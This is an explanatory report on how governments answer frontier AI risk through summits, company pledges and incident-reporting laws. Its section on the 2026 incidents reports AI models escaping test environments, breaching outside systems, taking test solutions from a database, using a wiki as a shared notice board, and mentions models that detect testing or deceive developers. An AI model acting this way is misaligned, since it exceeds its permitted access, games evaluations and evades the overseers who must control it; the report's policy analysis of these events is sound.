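# Government responses to frontier AI risk: summits, task forces and the time it takes to make binding rules

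## What would count as a binding safeguard, and who can create one?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since 2023, national governments have responded to the risks of these models mostly with international summits, voluntary company pledges, and expert bodies that test models or advise ministers. Only a few places have binding rules, mainly the European Union, some US states and parts of East Asia.

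A binding safeguard is a safety duty set by law, with a public body able to impose a consequence on anyone who breaches it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The distinction is a little blurry, because a legal duty can exist for months or years before anybody has the power to punish a breach, and a state can sometimes sue a company for misleading the public about its voluntary safety commitments.

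Every law also needs a test for which models it covers. In California and New York, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and The Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A bill in the US Congress would instead have the Department of Commerce designate models by what they can do, as the Gladewater Mirror reported in *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A capability test is more closely tied to danger than a count of operations, but it is harder to check.

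### The risks governments name

Frontier models are good at finding flaws in software, and attackers can use the same flaws that defenders find. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

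The fear about biological weapons is that a model could give a would-be attacker the expertise they lack. EU rules require providers of the most advanced models to address chemical, biological and nuclear risks, as The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

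Loss of human control means a model acts outside its developer's instructions or gets around the people and programs supervising it. The EU rules also cover this risk, and the bill in Congress lists attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown among the events developers would have to report. When California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that developers would spend their time on "hypothetical risks" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025).

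### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models internally, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never meant to release. Some of the models' usual refusals had been reduced for the test. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and took the test's solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing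 it by the time the two teams made contact.

Anthropic followed on 30 July, disclosing that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests because a configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Meta and Google later disclosed unauthorised intrusions of their own. By November, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri was saying that "every major AI lab" had identified the problem, according to CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because California had just sued OpenAI and no one else, but the other companies' disclosures support him.

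On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had requested that analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI conceded in its own report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

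Much of what came out next had happened outside that July window. Four security researchers found that between 11 May and 2 July agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a notice board for one another. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, as ABC Color reported in *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Other researchers wrote in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Another case, involving an Australian government health website, pushed the Australian government to promise legislation. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, put the number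 of known incidents at 80.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim spoke first, and the public accounts of the wiki and RubyGems cases came from outside researchers. A government that relied on companies to volunteer such news would have had incomplete information. On 4 September, three state legislators who wrote frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with independent verification (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They said AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act, but they did not see the pact as a replacement for law.

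### Five kinds of body

Who could have required anything of OpenAI before July? Most of the institutions that governments have built since 2023 could not.

A summit brings together heads of government or ministers, often with company executives. It can produce a declaration and collect pledges, but a country that ignores the declaration risks little more than embarrassment unless the participants later negotiate and ratify a treaty.

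An advisory panel or task force is a temporary group that gathers evidence and makes recommendations. It has no formal power, but its recommendations can shape legislation. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, his administration convened a working group of experts, and the Los Angeles Times traces the law he signed a year later to that group's proposals. Australia's review of the health website case made 18 recommendations. One was that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government accepted all 18, but agreeing to consider mandatory reporting does not require companies to report anything.

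An AI institute has technical staff and lasts longer. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release (pre-deployment evaluation). In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. An institute can discover that a model is dangerous, but it usually cannot order anyone to act on the finding.

New legal duties come from a legislature, which can write them out in full or authorise a minister or agency to fill in the details later through secondary legislation. They are enforced by a regulator, a public body that can demand information, give orders or impose penalties. The clearest example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about model security and outside evaluation. A company that gives incorrect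 or misleading information risks a fine, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, as Mondaq explained in *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Governments do not always assign these roles to separate bodies. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general has to go to court to obtain a penalty. Australia's plan divides the roles more clearly, as a new regulator would enforce the rules and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise.

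### From warning to enforcement

A safeguard usually starts with an accident or a warning from scientists or company insiders. A government then creates an expert body, which publishes advice. Somebody proposes a bill, and the legislature adopts it. Three later dates are easy to confuse. The duty starts to apply on the application date. A public body gains the power to penalise breaches on the enforcement date, which may be the same day or much later. First enforcement is the first time it uses that power.

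California took the early steps out of order, introducing its first bill before forming its expert group. Its second bill, Senate Bill 53, moved quickly. It was proposed on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September, according to the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after it was proposed.

The EU's AI Act shows how long after adoption enforcement can begin. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, with stages running to 2028. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, seventeen days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

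### One duty, from pledge to lawsuit

Incident reporting means telling a public body that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm or has escaped its limits. This duty is a good example to trace through these stages because by late 2026 it existed in nearly every form at once.

As a summit pledge, incident reporting would be a sentence in a declaration, such as "developers should share information about serious incidents with governments". This example is invented, but pledges like it are common. It sets no deadline, doesn't define "serious", and names no office to receive reports. If a company doesn't report an incident, no official has grounds to act.

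A company's promise can be more specific, since the company knows its own systems. In mid-September 2026 OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models faster. Later that month executives of six companies, including OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls". *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a CBS News report, describes the accord as voluntary. Journalists or customers can hold a signatory to its word, but a company that enforces its own promise also decides what the promise covers.

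A statute fixes the recipient and usually the deadline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that had adopted such a mandate for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The list has since grown, and other governments are partway there:

| Where | Deadline for a report | Body in charge | Stage in early December 2026 |
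|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | "without undue delay" | AI Office | Applies; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general for penalties | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours or 24 hours, depending on the incident | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Adopted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
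| US federal government | Seven days | Department of Commerce | Bill introduced |
| Australia | "rapidly" | A new regulator | Announced on 10 November 2026; no draft law |

The possible penalties are substantial. Help Net Security puts the maximum EU fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and California's law allows up to $1 million per violation. It is much less certain whether the duty covers the incidents people now worry about.

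Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems, as a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed a report about it, while Euractiv wrote eleven days after that confirmation that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesman is quoted confirming "an incident report" without naming the incident, which may explain the conflict. He also declined to give the date of the report, so outsiders cannot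 judge whether any delay was undue.

A deeper dispute is whether the reporting duty covers models still under test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack probably falls outside the duty because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Each side has some support in the facts, since one of the two models in the test had been released to the public and the other had not. The exemption argument will be stronger if the next escape involves only an unreleased prototype, which is likely to be the most capable model a company has.

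California's law has a different gap. According to the National Law Review's summary, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injury at Hugging Face. Another clause, on models that deceive their own developer to get around safety controls, might have covered some of the behaviour. OpenAI has asked the state to amend the law so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Even when a report is compulsory, the public may learn little from it. CalMatters (2025) found that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted.

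Enforcement has begun in both the EU and California. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), but the question about models in testing is still open. California was first to go to court. Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November 2026, but his claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which apply to any business. He argues in part that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive, as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

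California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. That is a small fraction of the maximum under the state's frontier AI law, but the money is probably secondary to the court order the state also wants, which would require OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments. If the state wins that order, a court will have created a binding safeguard that no legislature wrote, though it will apply only to OpenAI.

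## What have the international AI summits agreed?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and none produced a binding safeguard. The summits did produce declarations, a scientific report and one fairly detailed set of company pledges. The verbs in the declarations are a good guide to how much the signatories were willing to promise. Governments "resolve" to do something when they are announcing an intention, "recognise" something when they agree that it is true or important, and "take note" of something when they acknowledge that it exists without endorsing it, as they mostly did at the fourth summit.

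### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *France’s AI Action Summit* that the hosts capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI industries.

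All 28 countries represented, including the United States and China, and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of control. Getting the United States and China to agree to that description of the danger was probably the summit's main achievement.

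The signatories promised much less about what they would do. They set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". The word "respective" leaves each government to choose its own policy, and the signatories added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. A government that passed no law would not have broken the declaration. The signatories "encourage" the companies to be transparent about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration has no ratification procedure or penalties, and the only date it gives is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again.

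### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called the summit the start of "Phase Two", in which countries would take concrete steps. The South Korean minister, Lee Jong-Ho, described the goals as safety, innovation and inclusion, so the agenda had already begun to widen.

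Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the discussions but signed neither text, and the British hosts gave no reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had both signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Ministerial Statement's list of signatories.

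The Ministerial Statement is the most specific text that governments have agreed at any of the summits. The ministers recognised that a model would pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same about a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The 27 governments described this behaviour two years before OpenAI's models did something close to it by leaving their test environment.

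They also planned to work out, with companies and academics, the thresholds at which such risks become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The French summit's statement contains no thresholds.

The summits came closest to a pledge on incident reporting in an annex to the leaders' declaration. There the leaders listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps that their cooperation on safety science "may include". They did not settle who would do the monitoring or whether companies would have to report anything.

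### The company commitments, clause by clause

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were the most important text from Seoul for companies, and 16 of them accepted it on the first day. The American signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). MiniMax and 01.ai brought the number of Chinese signatories to three, although the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit.

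The commitments begin with a promise by each company to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. This is the only promise with a deadline. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The next eight clauses, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), set out what the framework should contain and how the company should follow it.

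To see how the clauses fit together, suppose a company worries that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

- **Clause I** is about assessment. The company assesses the risk before it releases the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider how well its safeguards work, and also, as appropriate, the results of tests by outside evaluators or its home government.
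- **Clause II** requires a threshold, meaning a level of risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it had adequate safeguards. Here the threshold might be that a person with an undergraduate degree in biology could produce a known pathogen with the model's help. The company explains how it chose the threshold and monitors how close the model is to it. A note at the end of the document adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.
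- **Clause III** covers safeguards. The company might train the model to refuse certain questions, and it should protect the unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
- **Clause IV** contains the promise to stop. The company decides in advance what it will do if the model reaches the threshold, and it continues only if it judges that its safeguards bring the remaining risk back below that level. If no safeguard can do this, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
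- **Clause V** commits the company to keep improving all of this and to take account of new standards and research.
- **Clause VI** is about internal accountability. Somebody at the company has to be responsible for the framework and have the resources to carry it out.
- **Clause VII** asks for public transparency, with exceptions for information that would increase the risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. The company should still share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as its home government, again "as appropriate".
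- **Clause VIII** asks the company to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to the framework. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by admitting it.

Clause IV is the strongest sentence that any of the summits produced. It covers the development of models as well as their release, though Donelan described it as a promise about release. The commitments also define frontier AI by what a model can do, whether or not it has been released. They would therefore cover the research prototype that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 if it was as capable as the best models of the day. By contrast, lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's reporting duty extends to models under test.

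The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. If it sets the threshold high enough, it will never have to stop. The commitments encourage input from governments on where the thresholds should be, but give no government a veto. The signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches to all eight clauses "evolve", if they explain the changes publicly. Arguably, a company could drop its promise to stop and still comply with the text if it published its reasons.

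The commitments are voluntary, but a published framework could have some indirect legal force, because a state could use it as evidence in a deception claim like California's against OpenAI.

### Paris, February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron wanted France's summit to be much bigger and more optimistic than the earlier ones. The Seoul summit had already dropped the word "safety" from its title, and France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. According to CSIS, the host's main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Many of the companies had published their safety frameworks by then, but CSIS noted that none presented one at the summit.

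The copy of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action counted 61 countries, perhaps from a later list. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The signatories set out six priorities, including wider access to AI, good effects on jobs, and sustainability. The concrete results were a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, a network of observatories to study AI and work, and a separate observatory to study AI's energy use. In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the first two summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk they named. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which ministers had discussed in detail nine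 months earlier.

Britain said it objected to the text because it was too weak. A government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, complained of a lack of "practical clarity on global governance" and of too little attention to national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The text is vague on both subjects, which gives the objection some support, and Britain did sign separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability at the same summit.

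Many observers doubted that this was the whole story. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States, which Downing Street denied. Britain's conduct at other summits is also a reason for doubt. The Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI, but Britain had signed at the earlier summits, which had the same limit according to a note reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). A year after Paris, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about global governance or national security, and this time the United States was willing to endorse as well.

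The American government did not set out its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the administration disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit is the best public evidence of the administration's thinking. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. From the public record, the two governments that refused to sign seem to have had nearly opposite complaints. The United States had signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, and the change of administration in January 2025 is the obvious explanation for the reversal.

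### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of these summits in the Global South. Many hoped it would help middle powers shape the technology and stop the benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

In the final count, 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency) endorsed the declaration. News reports give different totals, mostly because they date from different days. On 21 February the Indian government announced 88 endorsers, which the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations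 join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official text in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

The endorsers include the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The text requires little of them, as is likely for any text that all of these governments can accept. They "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of voluntary, industry-led measures, and refers to a shared library of technical tools and benchmarks.

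Companies made two voluntary pledges of their own, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, AI companies will help to produce evidence for policymakers about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns testing how well models work in different languages and cultural settings. The evidence on jobs could be useful to a labour ministry, since companies can see how people use their products and governments mostly can't. Neither pledge limits what a company may build or release, whereas clause IV of the Seoul commitments tries to.

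### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most durable product may be the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned but did not write. At Bletchley they backed a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, published under the new name shortly before the Paris summit, had over a hundred contributors.

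Bengio chairs the report and independent experts write it. More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominate members of a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the content. They summarise existing research and do not recommend policies. This arrangement lets governments with very different views support the same report.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in early February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. It describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks, and about which safeguards work, arrives slowly. Governments may lock in useless rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm evidence. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably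 predict how a model will behave in use. Some models can now tell when they are being tested, which widens the gap. Developers also keep much of the relevant information to themselves.

The incidents of summer 2026 illustrate the last problem, since much of the news about them came from victims and outside researchers. The dilemma is less severe for some rules than for others. A duty to report incidents does relatively little harm if the worry behind it proves mistaken, and it produces some of the evidence that governments lack. A mistaken ban on training models above a certain capability would do much more harm.

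### From safety to adoption

| Summit | Endorsers of the broadest government text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined later) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

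Critics think the summits have lost their purpose. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, urged countries not to sign the Paris text because it was so vague, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called that summit a "missed opportunity". They argue that models became far more capable after Bletchley while leaders turned their attention to other subjects. Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing processes at the United Nations and elsewhere.

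Others see the change as a concession needed to include more countries, or even as an improvement. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, from the Washington think tank New America, credited the organisers with including the "Majority World", but called for future declarations to address those countries' problems in more detail. A government with no frontier developer of its own has little say over how OpenAI tests its models, and may reasonably care more about whether its citizens can afford AI or whether it works in their languages.

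Wider participation probably explains less of the change than its defenders suggest. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which included passages on biological weapons and on models that evade oversight. Poorer countries were evidently willing to sign specific language about frontier risks when the hosts drafted it. Two other things changed between Seoul and Paris. The new host wanted to attract investment, and the new American administration saw talk of safety as an obstacle. Agreement is harder among 89 governments than among 27, and Russia and Iran would have been difficult partners for any text on security, but the language on frontier risks had already disappeared in Paris, before either country was listed among the signatories.

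The Bletchley declaration was never binding, so the public lost no legal protection when the summits' agenda changed. However, the summits stopped serving as deadlines for safety work. The companies had to publish their frameworks by a particular summit, and governments hoped to have their risk thresholds ready for the same one. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration gives companies or governments a similar safety task to finish before the next summit, which is due in Geneva in June 2027.

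## Have companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Companies have only partly kept their promises, and they have done best on the ones that were easiest to keep. Nearly every company describes what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Far fewer have shown that they protect their models from theft or share safety information with governments, and several of the largest have weakened their promises to stop work on a model they cannot make safe.

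### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, before the first summit, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Four of the commitments were to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four covered labelling AI-generated audio and images, public reporting on models, research into risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

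Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave a company a point when its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

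The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.) Some of those 11 hardly develop models of their own, so the promise never suited them well, but Meta does and also scored zero. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government.

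The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent but secret security would get nothing for it, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. The scoring was generous in other places. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The two scorers also disagreed at first on about a quarter of the answers, partly because the promises were vague. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, since the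 White House created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Four companies had done so by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By December 2025 twelve had, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Twenty companies had signed by then, so at least eight had still not published one ten months after the deadline.

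Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. It is therefore hard to attribute most of the gap between 18% and 54% to immature science.

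The weak areas include several that the Seoul text explicitly covers. Companies were supposed to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, but all of them scored below 25% on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies gave internal auditors no role.

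Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it. Checking whether a company follows its framework would require access to the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers how an outside reviewer might do this. The reviewer could grade the promises as written, which would take a lot of interpretation, or first turn each promise into specific controls, as auditors do in finance. For example, "we protect our weights" might become a list of the people with access and a log of every time they used it.

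### The latest scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public information and the companies' survey answers. The top three overall were Anthropic with 2.66 (C+), OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C) on the US grade-point scale, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

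No company got an A in any category. The weakest area was "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The reviewers called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". Fortune (2025) reported that eight companies had received only Ds and Fs for it in the previous edition.

The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its reviewers' judgements are harder to reproduce than 30 yes-or-no answers. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the survey, which left the reviewers with less information. Still, the institute's ranking broadly agrees with the other two studies where they overlap. Anthropic comes first or second in all three, and even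 the best companies score well below the maximum.

The reviewers' most important finding for governments was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed some frameworks getting weaker in 2025, often without a clear justification.

### Did governments get to test models before release?

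In the White House commitments, companies promised red-teaming by outsiders, but not specifically by governments. The clearer promise came at Bletchley in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test their new models before release.

Companies were slow to keep their promises. In April 2024 Politico reported that Britain's institute still had no pre-release access to most of the leading companies' models, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, objected to the prospect of separate tests in every country. His complaint about cost was reasonable, but Meta could have raised it before the announcement.

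Access improved later that year. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the American institute examine their models directly, and the British and American institutes jointly tested models from both companies. Two of the most important developers had therefore largely kept the promise, about a year late. Wang and colleagues found no comparable arrangement at the other 14 companies by the end of 2024.

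### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and called it "experimental". About three weeks later it published a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They complained about the delay and about how little Google had disclosed about any testing by governments and other outsiders.

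Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. But it said it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

Google has a decent defence for the delay alone, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a particular model's test results. The text does require companies to assess risks before release, which Google says it did. The "experimental" label is a much weaker defence, because the commitments define a frontier model by its capabilities, and members of the public could use this one from the first day. The parliamentarians' strongest complaint was about outside testing. Under the Seoul clause on outsiders, companies should explain what part governments play in assessing risk. The British government's own testers had played no part before this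 model's release, and Google did not say so until August.

No one was responsible for deciding who was right. Although Britain had co-hosted the summit where Google made the promise, 60 of its legislators had no better option than to write a letter.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

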